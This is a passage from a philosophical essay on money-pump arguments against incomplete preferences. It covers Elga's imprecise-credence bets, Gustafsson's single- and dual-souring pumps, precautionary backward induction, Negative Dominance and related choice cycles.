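| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent with an exact probability for H accepts the first bet if that probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%, so it always accepts at least one. For an agent whose range runs from 10% to 80%, each bet seems optional. But then the agent may refuse both and get nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed $5.

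The last two columns work like the two utility functions u₁ and u₂. Refusing both bets scores lower than accepting both in each column, just as A− scores lower than A on both functions. Neither refusal goes against the agent's preferences.

Elga's main premise is that refusing both bets is irrational, and he says he has no further argument for it. Isaac Levi, who defended imprecise degrees of belief, accepted that an agent may rationally refuse both in such a case. He thought that anyone who allows perfectly rational people to have indeterminate probabilities must accept this. Levi therefore rejects the counterpart of step 1.

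Elga then looks for a rule that would make each bet optional on its own but still forbid refusing both. Under one candidate, which he calls Sequence, each refusal is rational but the pair is irrational, which amounts to denying Rational Decomposition. He tests it on Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise degree of belief that it will rain. In one situation she has refused the first bet and is now considering the second. In the other, nobody offered her the first bet. Her beliefs and her possible winnings and losses on the second bet are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that the same choices must be rational for her in both. Under Sequence, however, she can refuse the second bet and still be perfectly rational only if she has not already refused the first.

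One might reply that Sequence permits the refusal itself in both situations, and that only Sally's record differs. Elga anticipates this reply and answers that if perfect rationality also requires avoiding irrational sequences, then it does require more of her in the first situation. His answer is close to the guidance argument, and someone who thinks that a person's record can be irrational even if no single choice in it is will probably resist it for the same reason.

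Elga uses Sally to argue against a second rule, Plan. Under Plan, an agent that refuses the first bet also forms a plan to accept the second, and must then carry it out. If Sally minds breaking her plans, she doesn't care only about money. If she doesn't mind, Plan rests on a bare rule against breaking plans, which Elga finds about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. Under a third rule, an agent's beliefs narrow whenever it acts. After it refuses the first bet, its range for H shrinks to between 60% and 80%, which makes the second bet attractive. That rule would let someone become confident of rain just by putting on a rain poncho.

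Elga agrees that refusing both bets is irrational, and he holds that an agent who does so must have made a faulty choice. He finds no acceptable rule for identifying the faulty choice when beliefs are imprecise, so he concludes that such beliefs are not perfectly rational. He therefore rejects the assumption in step 2 that the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

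### Why the second trade is not the mistake

Sally's case also helps to explain step 3, which rests on this principle:

**Decision-Tree Separability.** The rational status of the options at a node does not depend on any part of the decision tree that the agent cannot reach from that node.

At node 2 of the single-souring tree, the agent can no longer reach A. Its choice between B and A− therefore has the same rational status as it would for an agent that never had A and faced only those two options. That agent could choose A− without being irrational, because it does not prefer B to A−.

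Forward induction offers a way to resist this. An agent that uses it assumes, when deliberating, that its past choices were rational. At node 2 it can reason that if it takes A−, its first trade will have amounted to giving up A for A−, which is irrational. Since it assumes that the first trade was rational, it must keep B. This would help a defender of preference gaps, because the agent may then make the first trade and will never pay the fee.

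Gustafsson doubts that the agent has any reason at node 2 to care whether its first choice was rational. A is no longer available by then, and its loss is a sunk cost. He contrasts this with forward induction in game theory, where a player usually assumes that the *other* players' past moves were rational because this helps to predict what they will do next. Even if the agent treated its own past moves as evidence in the same way, it would have nothing left to predict, because node 2 is the last choice in the tree. The economist Mark Machina has tried to rebut the charge of sunk-cost reasoning. In Gustafsson's view, Machina shows only that earlier choices can affect the utility of the current options, not that this utility can depend on what the agent could have chosen earlier but didn't.

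The comparison with sunk costs is less damaging here than usual. Someone who sits through a bad film because she has paid for the ticket does something she would rather not do, but an agent that keeps B because it once gave up A does not, since it doesn't prefer A− to B. Gustafsson's reply gives a good reason to doubt that the agent is *required* to keep B, which is enough for step 3. It doesn't show that having this habit would make an agent worse off.

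He adds an argument from regret, which is meant to show directly that the first choice was the mistake. Suppose you have made both trades and now have A−. You have a reason to regret the first choice, since you turned down A, which you prefer to A−. You have no reason to regret the second, since the option you turned down then was B, which you do not prefer to A−.

In 1987, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden suggested that regret could protect people from money pumps, if they avoid paying for anything they would regret having turned down for free. Gustafsson objects that this regret is about the earlier choice. At node 2, the agent knows that it will not regret choosing A− over B, so regret gives it no reason to refuse the second trade.

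The argument from regret is persuasive up to step 4, but an agent that ends up with B has nothing to regret. If regret shows which choices were irrational, it shows at most that the first trade was irrational when the agent ends up with A−.

### Whether the first trade is irrational even if B follows

Gustafsson once held that view himself. In his 2016 paper on incompleteness and indeterminacy he argued that taking A− at node 2 is not irrational but makes the earlier trade irrational, and that rationality would have permitted the earlier trade if the agent had kept B. He notes that Ralf Bader made much the same suggestion in 2019. Both accept that the fault lies in the first trade when A− follows, and both part from the derivation at its last premise:

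**The Principle of Future-Choice Independence.** The rational status of an option at a node, and of the agent's credences and preferences there, does not depend on what the agent would in fact choose at later nodes.

Under the principle, whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent later chooses, but it can depend on the agent's *beliefs* about those later choices, as it does in backward induction. Imagine two people who both give up the law firm for the orchestra, with the same preferences and the same expectations about what they will do next. One stays in the orchestra, and the other pays the fee to return to the firm. If the principle is false, the first person's original choice may have been rational and the second person's irrational, although nothing distinguished the two people when they chose.

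We don't usually judge whether a bet was rational by whether it won. A defender of the older view can reply that the later choice, unlike the outcome of a bet, is up to the agent. Someone who moves to the orchestra and stays there has carried out a sensible plan, and it seems harsh to call her first step irrational because she might have done something else afterwards. But the older view has the awkward consequence that the agent can make its earlier choice irrational by taking A− at node 2, without choosing irrationally at node 2. At node 1, it could be sure that it was choosing rationally only if it already knew what it would do later.

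Future-Choice Independence can also be used against the rest of the derivation. By itself, it implies only that the first trade has the same status whichever option follows. Gustafsson starts from the case where A− follows, finds the trade irrational there, and extends the verdict to the case where B follows. Someone who is more confident that trading once and keeping B is rational can reason in the opposite direction. Then the first trade isn't irrational even when A− follows, and since the second isn't irrational either, Rational Decomposition must be false. Which way to argue depends on whether one finds the guidance argument more convincing than the claim that it is rational to trade A for B and stop there.

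The same premises apply to Elga's bets. Suppose that refusing both bets is irrational, that one of the two refusals must therefore be irrational, and that an agent with imprecise beliefs may refuse the second bet when considering it by itself. Then the first refusal is irrational, whatever the agent does next. The agent must therefore accept whichever bet comes first, so reversing the order would change which bet it must accept. This is odd but not contradictory, and it would rule out refusing both bets without requiring the agent to have exact probabilities. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, argues that Elga's case is incomplete because an acceptable decision rule gives the right verdict on the two bets. Sud then repairs the argument with a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for defenders of imprecise beliefs to avoid.

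### The rule that follows

If all the premises hold, the reasoning covers every tree of the same form, and Gustafsson arrives at this requirement:

**Minimal Unidimensional Precaution.** Suppose that

- X− is a souring of X, and the agent prefers X to X−,
- the agent does not prefer Y to X−,
- at one node it chooses between X and moving on to a second node, and at the second node it chooses between X− and Y, and
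- it knows at the first node which decision problem it faces.

Then the agent chooses X at the first node.

In the single-souring tree, X is A and Y is B. The condition that the agent does not prefer Y to X− serves the same purpose as step 3. If the agent preferred B to A−, taking A− at node 2 would itself be irrational, and we could infer nothing about the first trade. The rule therefore doesn't restrict an agent that is indifferent between A and B but prefers B to A−.

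Gustafsson's full proof proceeds by contradiction. Suppose an agent makes the first trade and violates no requirement of rationality, so that its beliefs and preferences are in order. Perhaps it will in fact keep B. We can still ask what would be true if it took A− instead:

- Its beliefs and preferences at both nodes would be the same as they actually are, because choosing differently at node 2 would not change anything of that kind in the past.
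- By Future-Choice Independence, those beliefs and preferences would still not be irrational.
- The sequence of choices would be irrational, by the premise about single sourings. So one of the two choices would be irrational, by Rational Decomposition.
- It would not be the second, by Decision-Tree Separability. So it would be the first.
- By Future-Choice Independence again, the first choice is irrational in the actual case too, where the agent may keep B. This contradicts the supposition.

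Gustafsson bases the claim about the past on a principle he calls the Fixity of the Macro Past. According to this principle, if an agent were to choose differently, every earlier fact that a measuring device could in principle have detected without significantly disturbing the physical system would still be the same. He limits the principle to such facts because the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that some undetected quantum facts about the past might be different. Beliefs and preferences are detectable in this way, so the limit doesn't affect the proof.

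An agent that obeys the rule refuses the first trade and keeps A, so it is safe from the single-souring pump even if it has a preference gap. The proof makes no assumption about how likely the agent thinks it is to take A−, so the rule applies even to an agent that is certain it would keep B. The rule is hardest to accept in that case.

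## The precaution principle and its objections

Minimal Unidimensional Precaution applies only to small trees shaped like the single-souring tree. It would not apply if the later node offered a third option, or if X− were less preferred than X without being a souring of it. Gustafsson also defends a more general rule, with an argument he calls slightly less conclusive.

### Precautionary backward induction

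The general rule compares two options by the outcomes each could lead to. A *rationally allowed outcome* of an option is what the agent would get from some available plan that starts with that option and continues with choices that are not irrational.

**Precautionary backward induction.** It is irrational to choose X over Y if

- some rationally allowed outcome of X is less preferred than some rationally allowed outcome of Y, and
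- no rationally allowed outcome of Y is less preferred than any rationally allowed outcome of X.

When the agent has a strict preference at every later node, each option has only one allowed outcome, and the rule amounts to ordinary backward induction. The rule goes beyond backward induction when a preference gap leaves an option with several allowed outcomes.

In the single-souring tree, keeping A has one allowed outcome, A. Trading has two, B and A−, because at node 2 the agent does not prefer B to A− and, by Decision-Tree Separability, A no longer matters there. A− is less preferred than A, so the rule's first condition holds. A is not less preferred than B or A−, so the second holds too. Trading is therefore irrational, and the agent keeps A. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution leads to the same choice, so either rule protects the agent from this pump.

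Gustafsson supports the general rule by pointing out that the first trade has a potential downside and no potential upside. It could leave the agent with A−, which is worse than A, but not with anything the agent prefers to A. For the minimal rule, he instead argues from premises about irrational sequences of choices. The two arguments are not equally vulnerable to the objections below.

### An agent that expects to keep B

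The agent controls the choice at node 2, and its preferences allow it to trade A for B and then turn down A−. Someone who leaves the law firm for the orchestra need not worry about paying a fee to go back, since she can stay in the orchestra. She likes that job no less than her old one, so it is hard to see what she needs to guard against.

As it stands, this shows only that she *can* stay. An agent that prefers B to A− has a reason to expect that it will keep B, but an agent with a preference gap has no such reason in its preferences. The objection is stronger if the agent has some other basis for predicting its choice. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will follow a tie-breaker rule whenever it prefers neither option, and he cites Teddy Seidenfeld and Wlodek Rabinowicz for this idea.

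In the model with two utility functions, an agent might settle every preference gap using u₂, the function that favours fulfilment. At node 2, B scores 10 on u₂ and A− scores −1, so this agent keeps B. Another agent might settle every gap using u₁, which favours income. It never trades A for B, because A scores higher on u₁ than both B and A−. Neither agent can end up with A−, because A scores higher than A− on both functions. The tie-breaker protects both agents without a precaution rule, but such a rule would still prohibit the first agent from trading A for B.

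Gustafsson replies that his argument for the minimal rule makes no assumptions about the agent's beliefs, so its premises should be no less plausible when the agent is certain that it will keep B. He suspects that the case seems puzzling because people confuse it with a different objection, that an agent certain to follow a tie-breaker rule would be irrational to depart from it. If so, taking A− at node 2 would be irrational and B would be the only allowed outcome of trading, so the general rule would not prohibit the first trade. The minimal rule as worded still would, because it depends on the agent's preferences and not on which later choices are irrational. But his derivation of that rule assumes that taking A− at node 2 is not irrational, so the derivation would fail. Gustafsson grants that this objection would block his argument, but it contradicts Decision-Tree Separability, so he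 postpones it to his discussion of resolute choice, the policy of sticking to a plan because one has adopted it.

The premises don't mention the agent's beliefs, but their plausibility may still depend on what the agent believes, and a critic can use the certain agent to test them. Gustafsson himself lets beliefs about later choices affect whether a choice is rational, as they do in ordinary backward induction.

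Two people might be considering leaving the law firm for the orchestra, each certain that she would stay there. Both have a preference gap between their current job and the orchestra. The first prefers the orchestra to the soured place at the firm. The second has a gap between those two as well, but she has always settled such choices in favour of fulfilment and knows that she would do so again. Although they are equally certain, precaution allows the first to move and requires the second to stay at the firm, because the second could later pay to return without being irrational at that point. Whether this difference matters depends on whether a rational agent should plan around what it expects to do or around everything it could do without being irrational. For an agent that really is certain, planning around what it expects to do seems more natural.

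### The later choice as a gamble

An agent may also have only a rough idea of what it will do at node 2. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to taking A−, and suppose it values the first trade at its average score on each utility function. With the scores used earlier, trading has the following averages:

- on u₁, 9*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 9*p*
- on u₂, −1*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 11*p*

Keeping A scores 10 on u₁ and 0 on u₂. Since 9*p* is always less than 10, keeping A does better on u₁ whatever the probability. On u₂, keeping A does at least as well as trading only if

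10 − 11*p* ≤ 0, so *p* ≥ 10/11,

or about 91%. At or above that probability, the agent prefers to keep A. Below it, the two functions disagree and the agent has a preference gap between keeping A and trading, so its preferences don't make the trade irrational.

The threshold is even higher if the fee is smaller. If souring subtracts *f* from both scores, the agent prefers to keep A only if *p* is at least 10/(10 + *f*).

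| Fee *f* | Lowest *p* at which the agent prefers to keep A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 53% |

The gap between A− and B remains only if the fee is less than 10, so the threshold is always above 50%. In this model, an agent that is at least as likely to keep B as to take A− therefore never prefers to keep A. The two precaution rules require it to keep A even when the chance of taking A− is one in a million, so expected-utility reasoning, at least in this form, does not lead to either rule.

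The result is different when the agent is indifferent between A and B. If both score (5, 5) and A− scores (4, 4), a gamble that gives A− with probability *p* and otherwise B averages 5 − *p* on both functions, so keeping A is better for any *p* above zero. Even a tiny chance of something worse breaks an exact tie. This may be why a downside without an upside seems like such a good reason to refuse, but options with a preference gap between them are not tied.

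A comment in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* gives a similar example with a small improvement instead of a small loss. Let A be a career as an accountant, A+ the same career with one extra dollar of salary, and B a career as a musician. A lottery gives a tiny chance of A+ and otherwise B. Neither outcome is worse than A, and A+ is better. Still, it seems reasonable to have no preference between this lottery and A. Someone who can't decide between the two careers would be unlikely to choose music just because it came with a tiny chance of being an accountant with an extra dollar of salary.

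Another participant objected that any agent with limited precision will have some gaps like this, and that a version with more precise preferences would do better by the agent's own standards, though usually not by much. The reply was that some agents have gaps because they have not bothered to work out the right way to complete their preferences, while for others there may be no right way. The objection works only against the first kind of gap. It also does not affect the calculation above, since the scores there are exact and the gap comes from having two of them.

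Gustafsson need not accept that the later choice is like a gamble. His derivation of the minimal rule does not involve comparing B with A−, and an agent's own choice is not random. But then the derivation is the only support for the rule, because the averages give the agent no reason to follow it.

### What counts as an upside

Trading A for B could gain the agent 10 points on u₂. The argument for the general rule does not count this as an upside, because the agent does not prefer B to A overall. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom for lotteries that also looks only at overall preferences between outcomes:

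**Negative Dominance.** If an agent prefers one lottery to another, then it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

His example is a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate at which to exchange them. She has a preference gap between keeping what she owns and trading two oranges for four apples, and another between keeping what she owns and trading two apples for four oranges. A lottery gives her an even chance of each trade. Its average result is one more apple and one more orange, which she would certainly prefer to what she has now. But the lottery always results in one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has. Negative Dominance therefore prohibits her from preferring the lottery.

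Lederman proves that, given natural assumptions about how preference gaps arise, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third does not change the preference between them. He keeps Negative Dominance and develops a consistent theory with a weakened form of Independence. The two-function model instead keeps Independence and violates Negative Dominance, because it compares lotteries by their average scores. If the consumer's scores on the two functions are the numbers of apples and oranges, the lottery averages (1, 1), and she prefers it to (0, 0).

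Negative Dominance casts doubt on these averages, but it supports only part of the case for precaution. If we treat the first trade as a lottery between B and A−, the axiom prohibits the agent from preferring to trade, because the agent prefers neither outcome to A. This corresponds to Gustafsson's point that there is no upside. However, the axiom never requires a preference, so the agent can satisfy it without preferring to keep A, and can instead have a preference gap between keeping A and trading.

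Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They describe someone who can take a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, or take the same job with an even chance of two other packages:

| Package | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain option | $160,000 | 35 days |
| Gamble, first outcome | $100,000 | 55 days |
| Gamble, second outcome | $200,000 | 5 days |
| Average of the gamble | $150,000 | 30 days |

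If she values both salary and vacation linearly, she would presumably prefer the plain option, which beats the gamble's average on both. She might do so even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the gamble's outcomes, which would violate Negative Dominance, although her preference seems sensible. In their view, the axiom amounts to an "overall-ranking fetish", because it makes people care about whether they prefer an outcome overall and not just about the considerations behind that preference, such as money and free time.

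The same criticism seems to apply to the argument from a downside without an upside, which gives no weight to B's fulfilment because B is not preferred to A overall. If the agent considers income and fulfilment separately, as Francis and Gustafsson recommend for gambles, income favours keeping A and fulfilment favours trading, unless A− is very likely. The two-function calculation gave the same result. Gustafsson can consistently hold both views, since one concerns chance events and the other concerns the agent's later choices. But he would have to explain why the considerations behind a preference matter in one case but not in the other.

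### A cycle of required choices

Rules of this kind can also produce cyclic preferences. The discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* includes a principle about gambles that resembles precautionary backward induction. One gamble *statewise-pseudodominates* another if the agent strictly prefers its outcome in at least one state of the world and, in every other state, either weakly prefers its outcome or has a preference gap between the two outcomes. Under the principle, the agent must prefer the first gamble to the second.

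To see how this produces a cycle, take an event with probability *p*. One gamble gives B− if the event happens and A+ if it doesn't. A second gamble gives A− if the event happens and B+ if it doesn't. The sourings and sweetenings are small enough to leave every gap between a version of A and a version of B in place. The principle then requires the agent to prefer

- B to the gamble on B− and A+, since B is better than B−,
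- that gamble to A, since A+ is better than A,
- A to the gamble on A− and B+, since A is better than A−, and
- that gamble to B, since B+ is better than B.

In each case there is a gap in the remaining state. The same event works for all four comparisons, so the cycle doesn't depend on switching the states between them, contrary to one participant's objection.

Francis and Gustafsson find a shorter cycle in the same principle, which they call Strict Statewise Maximality. Their three gambles have three equally likely states:

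| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

In state 1, G₁ gives A+ and G₂ gives A. In the other two states there is a gap between their outcomes, so the agent must prefer G₁ to G₂. For similar reasons, it must prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. Yet all three gambles offer the same chances of A+, A and B. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that we should reject the principle if rationality permits gaps that survive small sweetenings or sourings.

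A weaker principle avoids the cycle by only permitting agents not to prefer one gamble to another when the outcome of the first is certain not to be preferred to the outcome of the second. Francis and Gustafsson list Bales and colleagues among those who defend such a principle. Bales and colleagues call their modest dominance principle Competitiveness, and use it to argue against prospectism, a rival decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences. But a principle that only permits a lack of preference can't require the agent to keep A, so it would be no use as a rule of precaution.

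Precautionary backward induction does impose requirements, and it produces a similar cycle. The following calculation applies Gustafsson's definition to choice nodes instead of the gambles from the forum discussion. The agent can exchange voucher N₁ for either B− or A+, and voucher N₂ for either A− or B+. If sweetening adds 1 to both scores and souring subtracts 1, A+ is (11, 1), B+ is (1, 11), B− is (−1, 9) and A− is (9, −1). There is a preference gap between the two items on each voucher, so the agent may rationally take either one.

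| Choice | Possible downside | Irrational under the general rule | Does the minimal rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or N₁ | N₁ could lead to B−, worse than B | N₁ | Yes, it requires B |
| A or N₁ | A is worse than A+, which N₁ could lead to | A | No |
| A or N₂ | N₂ could lead to A−, worse than A | N₂ | Yes, it requires A |
| B or N₂ | B is worse than B+, which N₂ could lead to | B | No |

The rule's second condition also holds in every row. For example, N₁ could not lead to anything worse than A, because the agent has a gap between A and B− and prefers A+ to A. The agent must therefore choose B over N₁, N₁ over A, A over N₂, and N₂ over B. If it had to choose from all four at once, then for each option, the general rule would prohibit choosing it over one of the others.

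Minimal Unidimensional Precaution doesn't generate this cycle. It requires B over N₁ because B− is a souring of B, and A over N₂ because A− is a souring of A. It doesn't apply to the choice between A and N₁, since neither item on that voucher is a souring of A, or, for the same reason, to the choice between B and N₂. The rule only ever requires a fixed option over a further choice, so its requirements can't form a cycle. Gustafsson needs only this rule for his forcing pump, so the cycle doesn't undermine the pump.

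One could try to save more of the general rule by limiting it in the same way, so that it prohibits only moving on to a further choice. That would remove the cycle, but the limit would be hard to justify. An agent that keeps A when it could have had N₁ gives up a chance of A+ and avoids nothing it likes less than A. If a downside without an upside is a good reason to keep A in the single-souring tree, it should be an equally good reason to give up A for the voucher.

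A defender of Completeness can blame the cycle on preference gaps rather than on precaution. The cycle disappears if the agent is indifferent between A and B and any small improvement or loss breaks the indifference. The agent would then exchange N₁ for A+ and N₂ for B+, so the two vouchers would be equally good, and either would be better than A or B. More generally, if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, all the allowed outcomes of an option are equally good to it, and the general rule only prohibits choosing a worse option over a better one. If precautionary backward induction were beyond doubt, the cycle would therefore be an argument against gaps without the need for a money pump.

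However, Francis and Gustafsson show that one can also respond by giving up the rule. They reject Strict Statewise Maximality on the assumption that rationality permits preference gaps, though they say it is far from clear whether it does. A defender of gaps can treat precautionary backward induction in the same way, as a rule that works for complete preferences and fails for incomplete ones. The appeal to a downside without an upside is unlikely to change their mind, since it leaves out whatever counts in favour of B. So the general rule is a poor premise for an argument against gaps. The minimal rule is harder to dismiss, because it does not lead to the cycle and because rejecting it means also rejecting one of the premises from which Gustafsson derives it.

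## The dual-souring pump and the upgrade pumps

In the single-souring tree, an agent that follows either precaution rule keeps A, which it can take at node 1. An exploiter can remove this option by making both moves at node 1 lead to a further choice. Gustafsson calls the resulting tree the Dual-Souring Money Pump and traces it to the economist Peter Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988).

Hammond was commenting on an article by Teddy Seidenfeld about how to weaken Expected Utility Theory. Seidenfeld would rather give up ordering, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive, than Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries. He argued that giving up Independence leads to incoherent sequences of choices, whereas Isaac Levi's way of giving up ordering does not. Hammond opposed weakening the theory at all, and Seidenfeld (1988) replied to him. The tree matters to their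 dispute because an agent without complete preferences can end up with a needless loss after either first move.

### The tree and its four endings

The agent starts with A, as before, but now the preference gap has to survive a souring on either side:

A ≻ A−, B ≻ B−, A ∥ B, A− ∥ B, A ∥ B−

- **Node 1.** The agent either trades A for B and goes on to node 2, or keeps A and goes on to node 3.
- **Node 2.** The agent either keeps B or trades it for A−.
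- **Node 3.** The agent either keeps A or trades it for B−.

Suppose someone with a place at a law firm can swap it for a seat in an orchestra. If she swaps, she can later pay a small fee to return to the firm. If she stays, she can later pay the same fee to join the orchestra.

| Choices | Ending | u₁ | u₂ | Ending that is better on both functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, then keep B | B | 0 | 10 | None |
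| Trade twice | A− | 9 | −1 | A |
| Refuse twice | A | 10 | 0 | None |
| Refuse, then trade | B− | −1 | 9 | B |

Each branch contains one soured option, and the unsoured version of that option is on the other branch. The scheme depends on this arrangement. If A and A− were at the same node, the agent would take A, which it prefers. If A and B were at the same node, the agent could go there and avoid any fee.

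The agent has a preference gap between the options at each of the two later nodes. So, given Decision-Tree Separability, it can take the soured option at either node without being irrational there. Whatever the agent does at node 1, it reaches a node where it can take a soured version of an option it could have had unsoured. An agent that flips a coin at each node ends up with a soured option half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the single-souring tree.

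### Why precaution gives no help

Minimal Unidimensional Precaution applies only when one of the options at the first node is fixed. Here both options lead to a further choice, so the rule does not apply.

The general rule, precautionary backward induction, applies to trees of this shape but doesn't rule out either move. It rules out trading only if trading could lead to something worse than a possible result of refusing, and refusing could not lead to anything worse than a possible result of trading. Trading could lead to A−, which is worse than the A that refusing could lead to, so the first condition is met. But refusing could lead to B−, which is worse than the B that trading could lead to, so the second is not. By the same reasoning, the rule doesn't rule out refusing.

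Average scores do not favour either move. Suppose the agent expects to take the soured option with probability *p* at whichever later node it reaches. The averages are:

- for trading, 9*p* on u₁ and 10 − 11*p* on u₂
- for refusing, 10 − 11*p* on u₁ and 9*p* on u₂

These are the same two numbers in opposite order. They are equal when *p* is 1/2. Otherwise, the agent has a preference gap between trading and refusing.

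The agent pays a fee only if it uses different tie-breakers for its first and second choices. If it settles every gap by u₂, it trades and keeps B, and if it settles every gap by u₁, it refuses twice and keeps A.

The pump also needs Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity, the principle that if a gap survives a souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other. Suppose instead that any fee on B, however small, makes the agent prefer A. The agent would always keep A at node 3, so refusing at node 1 would lead only to A. It would in effect face the single-souring tree, and precaution would require it to refuse. The single-souring pump does not need Symmetry if the exploiter finds an agent that already holds the option whose souring preserves the gap.

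### A poor scheme for an exploiter

The exploiter starts with B. If the agent trades twice, the exploiter gets B back along with a fee. If the agent refuses twice, nothing changes hands. In the other two endings, the exploiter gives up B for A, with a fee in one and without a fee in the other. Gustafsson points out that such a swap need not be in the exploiter's interest or against the agent's.

Of the two soured endings, only A− violates the Principle of Unexploitability, because the agent never had B to keep.

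Gustafsson finds the same problem in the Three-Way Money Pump, which he credits to John Cantwell. It targets an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. At the first node, the agent picks which choice to face next: between A− and B, between B− and C, or between C− and A. Each fee is small enough that the agent strictly prefers the soured option in each pair, so it always pays. But an agent that starts with A and ends with C− has not paid for something it could have kept, and it prefers C− to A. The dual-souring pump is weaker still, because the agent's preferences do not require it to take the soured option at either later node.

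### A shorter argument against gaps

Gustafsson sets the dual-souring tree aside because it is a poor exploitation scheme. But an argument for Completeness may not need a good one if it shows that the agent chooses irrationally whatever it does. The argument below extends the reasoning behind Gustafsson's minimal precaution rule to this tree, though he does not make the argument himself.

1. Trading twice is irrational, because the agent pays for A when it could have kept A.
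2. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, the first trade is therefore irrational, even if the agent goes on to keep B. As in the single-souring tree, this follows from Rational Decomposition, Decision-Tree Separability and Future-Choice Independence.
3. Refusing and then trading A for B− is also irrational, because the agent could have had B for free.
4. By the reasoning in step 2, the refusal at node 1 is irrational, even if the agent goes on to keep A.

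Steps 1 and 2 need no new premise. Together they imply that an agent that starts with A must refuse at node 1, although neither precaution rule requires this.

Step 3 does need a new premise, because Unexploitability does not cover B−. The Irrationality of Single Sourings doesn't depend on what the agent had at the start, but it applies only if the agent can take the better option outright at the first node. In this tree the agent can reach B only by trading and then choosing B over A−. The argument therefore needs something like this:

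The **extended premise** concerns an agent that prefers X to X−, a souring of X. At the first node, the agent can move on to a choice between X− and Y or to a choice between X and Z. Under this premise, if the agent knows which decision problem it faces, it violates a requirement of rationality by moving on to the choice between X− and Y and then taking X−.

Elsewhere Hammond made a stronger assumption, which implies this premise. He assumed that an agent follows a plan only if it would choose that plan's result when choosing directly among the results of all available plans. In such a choice, the agent would not choose A− when A is available, or B− when B is available. Gustafsson notes that Unexploitability is weaker than Hammond's assumption. The extended premise covers only trees with two stages, so it avoids his endless series of offers, in which even a rational agent ends up with less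 than it could have had. But it assumes more than Gustafsson does.

If we accept it, both moves at node 1 are irrational. On the ordinary understanding of "irrational", this would leave the agent in a dilemma, but by Gustafsson's definitions it is a contradiction. He counts an option as irrational only if rationality permits not choosing it, and at node 1 the only way not to trade is to refuse. So if trading is irrational, rationality permits refusing, and refusing is not irrational.

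One way to remove the contradiction is to give up the assumption that the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational. The beliefs can't be at fault, because the argument works whatever the agent expects to do later, so the preferences must be. By Symmetry, every preference gap gives rise to preferences of this kind, and by Preferential Invulnerability, they are irrational even in agents that never face the tree. The result would be an argument for Completeness that needs only two stages of choice and no backward induction.

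### Are gaps irrational, or do the premises prove too much?

A defender of Completeness can accept the argument and conclude that preference gaps are irrational. They can point out that the dual-souring tree poses no problem for an agent with complete and transitive preferences. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, any fee breaks the tie, so it takes B at node 2 and A at node 3. If it took a soured option, the mistake would be at that later node, and the argument would give no reason to blame the choice at node 1.

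A defender of gaps can reply that the premises prove too much, because they make an agent irrational even when it loses nothing. An agent that refuses both offers still has the A it started with, has paid nothing, and doesn't prefer any of the other endings to this one. Yet the premises imply that its first refusal was irrational, because it *could* have gone on to pay for B. In an ordinary money pump, by contrast, the loss is the evidence that something has gone wrong.

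Johanna Thoma raises a related objection to the money pump for Independence. She argues that the pump relies on two standards of rationality. One judges a choice by the agent's preferences among the prospects still open, and the other by its preferences among the prospects that were open at the start. Gustafsson replies that these standards never conflict for an agent that satisfies Expected Utility Theory, so an agent forced to violate one of them is irrational, which is what the pump is meant to show.

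This reply has less force against preference gaps, because the agent in the dual-souring tree can satisfy both standards. It can trade and keep B, or refuse and keep A. Neither path goes against its preferences at any node or ends in something worse than it could have had. Both first moves count as irrational only because Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence together make the first choice irrational on account of a path the agent may never complete.

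In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false, so their conclusions are not theorems. The contradiction shows that we must reject at least one of the premises or the claim that preference gaps are rational, but it doesn't show which. Someone who rejects Future-Choice Independence can say that trading is irrational only if the agent then takes A−, and that refusing is irrational only if it then takes B−. Rejecting Future-Choice Independence would also remove the support for the minimal precaution rule, whereas someone who rejects only the extended premise can keep that rule.

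The extended premise seems the easiest to reject. Suppose the agent expects that if it trades at node 1, it will go on to take A−. It refuses the trade and later takes B−. Given what it expected, it turned down A−, which it does not prefer to B−. The original premise about single sourings avoids this problem because there the agent could take A immediately, without relying on its own later choices. The short argument therefore has fewer steps, but its new premise is harder to defend than the original.

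### Giving up an upgrade

An exploiter can also use an improved option instead of a fee. Suppose the agent starts with A+, trades it for B, and then trades B for A. For example, it could give up a place at a law firm with a signing bonus to join the orchestra, then return to the firm without the bonus, having lost the bonus but paid no fee.

This is the single-souring pump with different labels. A+ takes the place of A, and A takes the place of A−, because A is a souring of A+. The agent needs these preferences:

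A+ ≻ A, A+ ∥ B, A ∥ B

The pump is still non-forcing, and the minimal precaution rule still tells the agent to keep what it has.

The same preferences can also benefit the agent. If it starts with A, it could be offered B for A and then A+ for B, and accepting both trades would leave it better off than it began. Whether it gains or loses from such trades depends on the order of the offers.

### Paying to get back to A

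A commenter on Thornley's post suggested a different upgrade pump. The agent first chooses between A and C. If it takes C, it can pay a penny to upgrade to B, and then another to upgrade from B to A. It could end up with A and two pennies less, although it could have taken A for free at the start.

Let B− be B minus one penny and A−− be A minus two. The agent pays for both upgrades only if it prefers B to C and A to B by enough to cover the cost. It takes C at the start only if it does not already prefer A to C. The pump therefore targets these preferences:

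A ≻ B ≻ C, A ∥ C

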